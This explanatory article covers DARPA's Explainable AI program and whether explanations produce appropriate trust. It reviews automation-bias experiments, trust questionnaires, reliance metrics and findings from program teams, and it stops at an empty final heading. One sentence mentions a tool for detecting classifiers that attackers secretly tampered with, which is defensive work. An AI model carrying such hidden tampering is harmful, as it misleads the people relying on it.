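# Appropriate trust in AI through explanation: DARPA's 2016 goal and the evidence

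## What did DARPA mean by appropriate trust in AI?

Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that pays universities and companies to do high-risk research. DARPA announced the program in August 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The program aimed to produce AI systems that come with explanations, meaning information a system gives a user about why it produced an output or how it generally behaves. In its announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asked for machine learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems.

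Appropriate trust is trust that matches a system's actual reliability, high where the system succeeds and low where it fails. A user who believes every output, or none, does not have appropriate trust. Since DARPA set this goal in 2016, researchers have been trying to find out whether explanations produce this kind of trust or only make people more willing to accept whatever the system recommends.

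The problem came partly from AI's success. Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so a record of the inference steps could serve as the basis of an explanation. Those systems were expensive to build and broke easily on real-world cases. The machine learning systems that replaced them performed much better, but they build their own internal representations, which people cannot read. The program's manager showed prospective bidders a set of slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), that listed the questions users of such a system are left with, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" A good explanation was supposed to enable users to answer them.

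DARPA had in mind users who depend on an AI system's output to do their job and have to decide what to do with it. The announcement gives two examples. The first is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large amounts of data. Many are false alarms, and the algorithm can get worse over time as the data change, so the analyst has to decide which items deserve more work and which can go into a report as evidence. The second is a test operator who must decide how and when to use a newly developed autonomous system, such as a drone, on future missions, often in conditions its designers did not plan for. A general level of trust, high or low, is not enough for either user, because the analyst needs to know which recommendations to doubt and the operator needs to know which missions the system should not be used for.

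### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting them wrong

DARPA's idea of appropriate trust comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and in particular from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004). They defined trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance, in their account, is the behavior of accepting the system's advice or letting it act. They argued that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on, or may judge that doing so is more trouble than it is worth.

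In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways that reliance on automation can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the plane into a crash, and with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost any benefit the controllers offered. For AI that gives advice, the corresponding errors are over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice.

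Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rarely the target occurs. Suppose one item in a thousand matters, and a detector flags all of those items but also one percent of the rest. It will raise about ten false alarms for every real find, and people will learn to ignore it. DARPA's analyst faces a similar situation.

Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They add two properties that are important for explanations. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Functional specificity is how far a person's trust distinguishes between the machine's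 functions and modes, rather than applying equally to the whole machine.

The psychologists whom DARPA funded to study explanation took up the same idea. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguish justified trust, unjustified trust, justified mistrust and unjustified mistrust. Trust is justified when the system deserves it. People always have some mixture of the four, because each state applies to a particular task and situation. For example, an analyst might rightly trust a system to find trucks in daylight footage and wrongly trust it at night. The mixture also changes over time. In one of the paper's examples, a skeptical user reads a good explanation and moves into justified trust. Then the system misclassifies an image in a way no human would, and the user swings to unjustified mistrust and doubts all its classifications. Further explanations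 and more time trying out the system may bring the user back to a sensible position.

Raising trust everywhere corrects unjustified mistrust but makes unjustified trust worse. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| Analyst | Accepts | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, cannot tell right from wrong | 60 | 12 | 32 |
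| The same analyst after something raises trust across the board | 90 | 18 | 8 |
| Acceptance matched to the system's average reliability, still cannot tell | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Can mostly tell right from wrong | 80 | 4 | 4 |

The boost in trust cuts under-reliance from 32 cases to 8 and raises over-reliance from 12 to 18. Total errors fall from 44 to 26, so by a simple count the boost helped, as it generally will when a system is right more often than not. But if following bad advice does more than four times as much harm as ignoring good advice, the analyst was better off cautious. The third analyst accepts advice exactly as often as the system is right and still makes 32 errors, so calibration on average is not enough either. Only the last analyst has the discrimination DARPA wanted, the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones.

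### Automation bias

By 2016, there was already good evidence that people have trouble trusting automation appropriately, even under favorable conditions. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on this bias, which compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid.

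In the experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each ran eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told this group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate, so the students could find the right answer on the screen whenever the aid failed.

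Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41 percent) when it stayed silent, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3 percent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (about 65 percent), and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

Students who had the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. As in the table above, more reliance on a mostly reliable system improves the average but produces new errors when the system fails.

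The students relied on the aid too much in their behavior, even though their trust in it, as an attitude, was too low. The aid announced 94 percent of events and gave correct instructions 94 percent of the time, but the students put both figures at about 82 percent. One likely reason they over-relied is that they had handed over the job of watching. Skitka found that the more strongly students felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more of its wrong instructions they tended to follow, with a correlation of 0.66.

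Professionals can do poorly too, although they have more at stake than students in a laboratory. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

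In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that explicitly teaching them about both kinds of error reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. Telling students to verify everything the aid recommended made no reliable difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" next to each recommendation. Adding a second crew member did not help either.

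None of these aids explained its advice, so the experiments cannot show what an explanation would have done. They do suggest that more information alone may not prevent over-reliance, because the students could have checked perfect information at a glance and often did not. To reduce over-reliance, an explanation therefore has to get users to check the advice as well as give them something to check it against.

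### The 2016 evaluation framework

DARPA had to turn its goal into something it could measure. Gunning's slides set out five categories.

| Category | What DARPA proposed to look at |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and how useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether the user understands individual decisions and the model as a whole, knows its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene |
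| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions and work, with some artificial tasks to diagnose understanding |
| Trust assessment | "Appropriate future use and trust" |
| Correctability ("Extra Credit") | Whether the user can identify and correct the system's errors, and keep training it |

DARPA's framework lists five items under the user's mental model, meaning the user's understanding of how the system works and when it fails. Trust, though part of the program's statement of purpose, gets only one line, which restates the goal without proposing a way to measure it. DARPA described the framework as initial ideas and wrote that "measuring explanation effectiveness is a research challenge in its own right." Developers had to propose their own measures for the first phase, while a government evaluator worked with them on common measures for the second. DARPA also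 allowed that explanations could do harm, since its evaluation plan describes them as contributing "positively or negatively" to the user's work.

Task performance could only partly have replaced the missing trust measure. If users accept or reject advice and the evaluator scores the results, appropriate reliance should improve the score. But where a system is usually right, anything that makes people more compliant will also tend to improve their scores. The second analyst in the invented case scored far better than the first without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. A performance gain is therefore not enough to establish that trust has become more appropriate, and evaluators have to look separately at the cases where the system was wrong.

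By 2019, Gunning and Aha had renamed the category "Appropriate Trust and Reliance" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* and defined it as the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and decisions, and when not to. This sharper definition is a better target because it describes an ability, so a higher trust rating no longer counts as success, and because it covers the user's behavior as well as their attitude. Their list of measures adds the quality of the explanation, judged against set criteria, and leaves out correctability.

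The program's language was not always this careful. In the same article, Gunning and Aha write that the teams were assessing how well explanations improve "user trust", and they describe one team's interface as "engendering trust in automation". A developer could easily read these phrases as a request for more trust. The program's psychologists were stricter in their literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) include persuading the user among the goals of explanation, but say that persuasion should result only from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it.

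### How explanation was supposed to produce appropriate trust

The program's psychologists also worked out why an explanation should have this effect. In Hoffman and colleagues' account, a user first receives some instruction and forms a rough initial mental model of the system. The system then makes recommendations and explains them. If the explanations are good and satisfy the user, the user revises the mental model to bring it closer to how the system works. This better model improves the user's performance with the system and makes the user's trust appropriate.

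For example, a system might label a video clip as showing two trucks being loaded and highlight the parts of the image that led to the label. After a few dozen clips, the analyst notices that the highlights are on the trucks' outlines and hardly ever on the cargo. The analyst concludes that the system will probably mistake parked trucks for trucks being loaded. Without being told to trust the system more or less, the analyst starts checking clips with that label by hand and accepting the system's other labels.

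It is a sensible story, and Hoffman and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Each link in it could fail.

The first link is from explanation to mental model. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish an explanation's goodness, which independent researchers can judge in advance, from the user's satisfaction, which is a feeling of having understood. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so a user can be satisfied but mistaken. An explanation can even reinforce a faulty mental model by making the user less curious, for instance if it gives too much detail or leaves no room for questions.

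Before the program started, evidence was mixed on whether a better mental model leads to better performance. If it did, a test of performance would also test understanding, but Hoffman and colleagues warn that this is "not to be taken for granted". They cite earlier research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

The links from mental model to trust, and from trust to reliance, have the least support. Hoffman and colleagues write that appropriate reliance "presumably" depends on appropriate trust. The automation bias experiments give a reason to doubt this, because people can know in general when a system fails and still not notice it failing while they are busy with something else. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges did not, which is most of the mental model the task required, but they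 still followed the aid's wrong instructions. The pilots could state the correct rule about engine fires but did not apply it.

The XAI program's goal is also in some tension with Lee and See's older theory. In that theory, trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely, whereas the program aimed to build trust through understanding. The two are compatible only if partial understanding is enough. The analyst needs to know roughly where a neural network's answers go wrong, but not how it computes them.

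Explanation may not be the only way, or the best way, for users to learn when to rely on a system. Hoffman and colleagues also hypothesize that reliance will be appropriate if the user has been able to explore the range of cases the system handles well, including hard cases at the edge of that range. A person could do that by watching the system succeed and fail, without any explanations. To show that explanations produce appropriate trust, an experiment therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same experience with the system but no explanations.

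## How can researchers tell whether trust is appropriate?

An experiment on appropriate trust needs a way to measure it, which DARPA's 2016 framework did not supply. Researchers can measure trust itself fairly easily by asking users about it in a questionnaire. To tell whether that trust is appropriate, they also need to know when the system was right and what the user did with its advice.

### The Jian scale

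The most widely used questionnaire about trust in machines is the Trust in Automation Scale, or Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) had already described how they built it. Earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust, and the team wanted to start from what people associate with the word "trust".

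The team began by asking seven graduate students of linguistics or English to sort a long list of words by whether they had to do with trust, and to add words of their own. That left 96 words. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of about -0.95, so the team treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. They kept 30 words and had another 30 people rate the similarity of all 435 pairs. The team then used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar items, to sort the words into 12 groups, and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "cruel" and "harm" became a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome, and a group that includes "honesty", "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable".

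Users rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and the other seven are positive. Researchers typically reverse the ratings of the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 ratings. One positive statement is "I am familiar with the system", so a user can score higher just by having used the system for longer.

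Nobody in the three studies rated an actual system. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and suggested validating it by making a system gradually worse and checking whether users both rely on it less and rate it lower. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025) noted that it is unclear whether anyone tested the final statements during development. They also noted that the word groups behind the statements seem to match the results for trust between people, not trust in machines. That may only be a labeling mistake, because the text and figures of the 1998 report are inconsistent about which groups are which.

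In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the survey itself skews answers toward positive ratings. An average score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two groups that take the same survey is safer, since the bias should affect both.

The scale did better in a larger test, reported in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025). In each of two studies, 270 people read a short description of someone using an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The AI performed well or badly in the first study, and acted with high or low integrity in the second. For every application, people gave the better system much higher scores, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. The scores also predicted how willing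 people said they were to use the system. The answers fell into two related factors, trust and distrust, rather than Jian and colleagues' single dimension, though McGrath and colleagues allow that the reversed items may have caused the split.

These results are good evidence that people score a system higher when they believe it is better. But the participants did not use any AI system or decide whether to accept its advice, and McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behavior. The studies also compared whole systems, while DARPA's analyst has to judge individual outputs.

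### The XAI program's own scales

Hoffman and colleagues put together two questionnaires for the XAI program, one for trust and one for satisfaction with explanations. The trust scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. Most come from Cahour and Forzy's 2009 scale for people learning to use cruise control, and three come from other scales, including Jian's. Hoffman and colleagues did not test the finished scale, but argued that it must be reliable because its statements overlap with those of scales that had tested well.

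One of the statements is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If a system is right 80 percent of the time, a user who understands it well should disagree, and so will get a lower trust score than a user who always believes the system. The highest score on this item is therefore a sign of over-trust.

Hoffman and colleagues' advice on when to measure trust was better. They pointed out that existing scales treat trust as a fixed state and measure it once, after participants finish their tasks. Because trust changes with experience, they recommended asking some of the questions after individual recommendations or explanations, and the full set midway and at the end. Asking repeatedly could also bring researchers closer to measuring appropriate trust. If users rate their trust in each recommendation before learning whether it was right, researchers can check whether the ratings are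 higher for the right ones. Twelve questions are too many to ask that often, so McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three: whether the user is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two further studies with about 180 people each, the short version gave much the same results as the full one.

The explanation satisfaction scale has eight statements on matters such as whether the explanation has enough detail and is useful for the user's goals. Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale in two ways.

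The researchers first asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting on XAI whether each candidate statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped one statement that many found confusing. Although they used a lenient test that counted "useful" votes along with "essential" ones, average agreement ranged from only 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, on a scale from -1 to 1. The guideline they cite sets a minimum of 0.50. Most of the raters were people who build or study such systems, rather than people who would have to use them.

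Then eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at Hoffman's institute, used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. With so few people, the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.08). An average of 42.75 is also impossible for eight statements rated from 1 to 5, which add up to 40 at most, so either the volunteers used a longer version of the scale or the report contains an error.

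Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but the evidence shows only that people probably give lower ratings to explanations that researchers have deliberately made sparse, irrelevant and partly false. None of the explanations in the test was about an AI system's decision, and nobody checked whether satisfied users understood more or made better decisions.

The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), makes more modest claims. It leaves out the results from the 35 raters and the eight volunteers, describes the team's own tests as "small-scale, targeted studies" and calls for proper validation. The trust scale is unchanged, but the satisfaction scale loses one statement, leaving seven. The dropped statement was about whether the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the system and when not to, and it was the only one in either questionnaire that directly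 addressed DARPA's goal. Hoffman and his coauthors now also question the idea of calibration itself. They argue that trust is not a single state that settles at one ideal value, as calibration assumes.

### Why a trust score is not enough

The main problem with a trust score is that it does not measure whether the system deserves the trust, and better questionnaires would not solve this. If an explanation raises the average score on the Jian scale from 4.5 to 5.5, researchers cannot tell whether users were underrating the system before or are overrating it now. Nobody knows which score would be correct for a system that is right 80 percent of the time, because the scale's units do not correspond to accuracy. Even a correct score would not be evidence that users can tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

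People also do not always act on the trust they report, as with the students in Skitka's flight simulation. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that one user may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, while another may have to rely on a system they distrust.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

The alternative is to watch what users do. Researchers give them a set of cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, and work out two rates:

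- **Acceptance of right advice** is the share of the AI's right answers that the user accepts. Whatever is missing from 100 percent is under-reliance.
- **Acceptance of wrong advice** is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user accepts, which is over-reliance.

For a user with good discrimination, the first rate is high and the second is low. In the invented example below, a user decides 100 yes-or-no cases with help from an AI that is right on 80. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always produces a correct decision.

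| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 35 points | 15 points | 70 points |
| All advice accepted | 68 | 92 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 80 | 88 |

With explanation A, the user now accepts four out of five wrong answers, and the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers drops from 35 points to 15. Explanation A would still look like a success if researchers measured only acceptance, which rises from 68 to 92, or only accuracy, which rises from 72 to 80. The user would also have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer without reading it. With explanation B, the user accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and makes better decisions than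 the AI would have made alone.

The difference between the rates is a rough measure because it must shrink as both rates approach 100 percent. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. Its statistic d′ corrects for the shrinkage by converting each rate into a position on the normal curve and subtracting one position from the other. Here d′ is 0.93 without explanations, 0.80 with A and 2.12 with B, so A makes discrimination slightly worse and B makes it much better.

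### Asking for the user's own answer first

These rates leave out what the user would have decided without the AI. If the user already thought the answer was yes, and the AI's answer is also yes, accepting the advice reveals little about how the user treats advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two ratios that require users to answer each case before they see the advice and again afterward. As Raees and Papangelis describe them:

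- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the user switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the user kept the right answer.

To apply them to the example, suppose the user's first answer is right on 50 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and on 17 of the 20 it gets wrong. Suppose also that the user never changes an answer the AI agrees with. The AI could then correct the user in 30 cases and mislead the user in 17.

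| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 10 of 30 (33%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 17 (71%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 16 of 17 (94%) |

Explanation A has the highest relative AI reliance of the three, so a researcher who reported only that ratio would pick the wrong explanation. Relative self-reliance shows that, with explanation A, the user gives up 13 of 17 correct answers when the AI disagrees.

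The ratios have drawbacks of their own. They ignore cases where the user and the AI make the same mistake, so an explanation that helped an analyst notice a shared mistake would get no credit. People also have to answer before they see the AI's advice, which may make them think harder about a case than they would at work, where the advice is often already on the screen.

### Three competing definitions

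Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behavior, and sorted the 22 they found into three views. Ten studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the user's final decision with the AI's advice. Another ten use the appropriateness view, which is Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Two use the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues (2023), which assesses whether the AI's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful. Researchers can describe the same behavior quite differently depending on which view they use.

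| What happened | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right, user switches | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| User right, AI wrong, user switches | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| User and AI both wrong, user keeps the answer | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
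| User and AI both right, user keeps the answer | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The same term can have more than one formula. One formula that Raees and Papangelis give for over-reliance is the number of times users changed a right first answer to a wrong one, divided by the number of times the user and the AI disagreed at first. With explanation A, that is 13 out of 47, or 28 percent. By the simpler definition, the share of wrong advice that the user accepts, over-reliance with the same explanation is 80 percent. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same formula.

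The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision. Explanation A would have scored higher than no explanation on that measure. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Twenty studies tested novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to professionals like DARPA's analyst.

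Raees and Papangelis also counted studies by their effect on appropriate reliance. Seven found an improvement, five found harm and six found no clear effect. The approaches that helped included making users think before they accept advice, offering a second opinion and giving explanations in the form of a deductive argument. Explanations that point to similar examples or highlight important features had no clear effect, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty. The harmful group includes conditions that were not attempts to improve reliance, such as difficult tasks and a bad first impression of the AI. The tally also gives every study equal weight, regardless of its size or how it defined appropriate reliance.

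## What did DARPA's research teams find?

DARPA's teams worked from May 2017 to 2021 without an agreed measure of appropriate trust. Eleven teams from universities and companies built AI systems that produced explanations. A twelfth, led by Robert Hoffman at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. The teams worked with the AI of the time, such as image classifiers and agents that drove simulated cars, so their findings may not apply to today's chatbots.

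DARPA set two problem areas to match the two users in its announcement: data analytics for the intelligence analyst and autonomy for the test operator. According to Gunning and Aha, five teams worked on analytics, three on autonomy and three on both.

Oregon State University's team worked on the operator's problem. It built agents that learned to play a real-time strategy game, and an interface where testers could look through thousands of an agent's decisions and get explanations in pictures and words. In pilot studies, the team examined how people navigate an agent's game and explain its choices. Gunning and Aha thought examining the reasons for an agent's decisions might help users find its flaws and improve their trust. These goals conflict when the agent is bad, because a tester who finds serious flaws should trust it less.

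The plan for the evaluations had four conditions:

- **Without explanation:** people do a task with the team's system, but see no explanations.
- **With explanation:** the same system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Partial explanation:** people see only some parts of the explanations, so that researchers can find out which parts matter.
- **Control:** people use a state-of-the-art system that is not explainable.

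Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. DARPA assumed that explainable models would tend to be less accurate, so the control condition let a team check whether its users would have been better off with an ordinary system.

### How the program changed

DARPA originally wanted every team to test its system on one of two common problems in the second phase. It dropped this idea because it decided that trying many approaches in many domains would be more valuable. That variety makes the experiments hard to compare. If explanations helped in one team's study but not in another's, the difference could be due to the explanations, the task, the AI's accuracy or the choice of measure.

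Evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory developed a scoring system for the teams' study designs. It covered elements such as the task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score meant that a study was a sound test of its explanations, whether or not they worked.

The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the other teams' results. DARPA's managers later said this "proved to be a bridge too far". The team produced descriptive models, including the chain from explanation to mental model to appropriate trust, and these helped the other teams design their studies. DARPA had planned to test the whole chain against the program's combined data but never did.

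### DARPA's takeaways

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part on their own, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Matt Turek, who managed the program from 2019, listed six takeaways in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021). The right-hand column of this table sorts them by topic.

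| Takeaway | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Users prefer systems that give explanations with their decisions | Preference |
| Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for them to help | Performance |
| The mental effort of interpreting explanations can hinder performance | Performance |
| Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and especially in edge cases | Probably performance, with a bearing on appropriate trust |
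| Measures can change over time | Measurement |
| Letting users advise the system improves trust significantly more than explanations alone | Level of trust |

None of the six findings is that explanations made trust more appropriate. The fourth comes closest, since explanations that are most helpful when the AI is wrong could reduce over-reliance. But Turek does not say what "helpful" means or give figures. The only report he cites for the list dates from May 2019 and covers the program's first evaluations, so it is unclear how much the later studies contributed to it.

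The last takeaway comes from work by Kim and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2018 and 2020, on self-driving systems that accept users' advice as written rules. Turek presents the result as a gain in trust, which on its own could be good or bad. He also reports that the advice made the car safer, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. To find out, researchers would have to check whether people's trust rose only in situations where the advice had improved the car's driving.

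DARPA's managers still described the goal inconsistently at the end of the program. In the abstract of their closing summary, they described the aim as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, but in the main text they kept the original phrase "appropriately trust".

The program had some successes that do not depend on trust. Berkeley's "guided zoom" method used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and raised its accuracy on bird species from 82.3 to 85.0 percent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding classifiers that an attacker had secretly tampered with. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. Both projects used explanation methods to improve or inspect a system rather than to help someone decide whether to accept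 its advice.

### Predicting when the system will fail

The team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed one of the program's most direct measures of appropriate trust. In *X-ToM*, Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019) turned Hoffman and colleagues' categories of justified trust and justified mistrust into two percentages. Justified positive trust is the share of the system's successes that the user expected, and justified negative trust is the share of its failures that the user expected.

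Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. A user who expects it to succeed on 72 of those 80, and to fail on 5 of the other 20, has a justified positive trust of 90 percent and a justified negative trust of 25 percent. A user who expects it to succeed every time scores 100 percent and 0 percent. If a user cannot predict which images the classifier will label correctly, the two scores add up to about 100 percent, however trusting the user is. A total well above 100 percent is therefore evidence that the user has some ability to predict this.

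UCLA's system, X-ToM, recognized body parts, poses and actions in photographs of people. It could find a part such as the left arm directly from the image, from smaller parts it had already found, or from a larger part that contained it. It explained itself through a sort of dialogue. The user saw a blurred photograph and had to work out, for example, whether the person was walking or running. When the user asked about a body part, the system unblurred a small circle that showed evidence it had used. It chose each circle using a running estimate of what the user already understood, which is the "theory of mind" in its name.

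The estimate made the dialogues shorter. In 500 test games, users solved 81.3 percent of the tasks with an average of 10.5 circles. With a version that lacked the estimate, they solved 77.1 percent and needed 28 circles.

To measure trust, Akula and colleagues recruited 120 people from the university's psychology subject pool and divided them into three groups. One group used X-ToM, another saw only the system's answers, and the third saw the answers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced the output. Everyone then predicted what the system would get right and wrong on new photographs. The X-ToM group had significantly higher justified positive trust and justified negative trust than either other group (p < 0.01). People who saw saliency maps did no better than people who saw no explanation.

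This is good evidence that some explanations help people anticipate a system's failures, and that a popular kind may not. The comparison probably favored X-ToM, though. The test included questions about the three ways of finding a body part, which X-ToM's circles illustrated and the saliency maps did not. X-ToM was also interactive, so the benefit could have come from the dialogue rather than the content of the explanations. Akula and colleagues report a gain in "reliance", but they mainly measure it by how accurately people predict the system's results. Participants did not have to accept or reject the system's advice in this test.

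Learning to predict the system also took time. In an additional experiment with eight people, participants' predictions improved significantly only after two and a half sessions for the simplest way of finding a body part, and after four and a half for the other two.

The team later explained an image's label by telling users the smallest change in the image's features that would change the label (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *CX-ToM*). For example, the classifier would call a dog a thylacine, an extinct striped marsupial, if the dog had stripes. They report that these explanations also beat saliency maps on justified trust.

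Rutgers University's team explained an AI's decisions by showing users examples that its method had picked to teach them how the AI reasons. Working with GE Healthcare, the team tested this on radiologists and an AI that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the AI's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. They had apparently formed a good mental model of the AI, but to know when to trust it, they also had to know when its answer was wrong. Gunning and Aha report, without giving figures, that explanations let users "accurately calibrate trust" in another Rutgers experiment, which used familiar kinds of images.

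### Taking control from a worse driver

The Berkeley team tested whether people would intervene more often with a worse system. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), which DARPA partly funded, starts from the idea that most of what a robot does hardly matters. A car on an empty highway can drift slightly left or right without harm, but a car must slow down at once if the one in front brakes hard. The paper calls situations like the second one critical states.

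The method finds these states using the robot's estimates of how well each action will turn out. A state is critical if the best action's estimated value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a set threshold. The user then sees what the robot does in some of these states. If it does the wrong thing in one of them, or treats an unimportant situation as critical, the user can decline to use it. If an obviously dangerous situation is missing, the user knows to take over when it comes up.

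Huang and colleagues trained two driving systems in a highway simulator. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people on Mechanical Turk saw both systems. A third of them saw each system in ten critical states, a third saw it in randomly chosen states, and a third watched it drive for a minute. All sixty then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

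People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse system than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. In questionnaires, the critical-states group also tended to trust the better system more, but that difference was not significant. Huang and colleagues could have missed the effect if they had used only a trust questionnaire.

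The critical-states group was also less willing than the other groups to take control from either system, including the worse one. The explanations thus raised trust in both systems and also helped people distinguish between them. Whether this would make driving safer depends on in which situations people stopped intervening. Huang and colleagues pooled the answers for all seven critical situations, so their main result does not establish that people took over in the situations the worse system could not handle.

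An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 72 people and the video game Pong, is less encouraging. Participants noticed blatant errors but were not good at drawing conclusions from what the examples left out. They trusted the system much less after seeing it make an obviously wrong move in a critical state, but their ratings did not fall significantly when the examples revealed a subtler problem, such as a missing critical state. Almost half of those who had seen the system handle both kinds of critical state correctly still wanted to take control in one of them.

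### Losing trust in a fake-news detector

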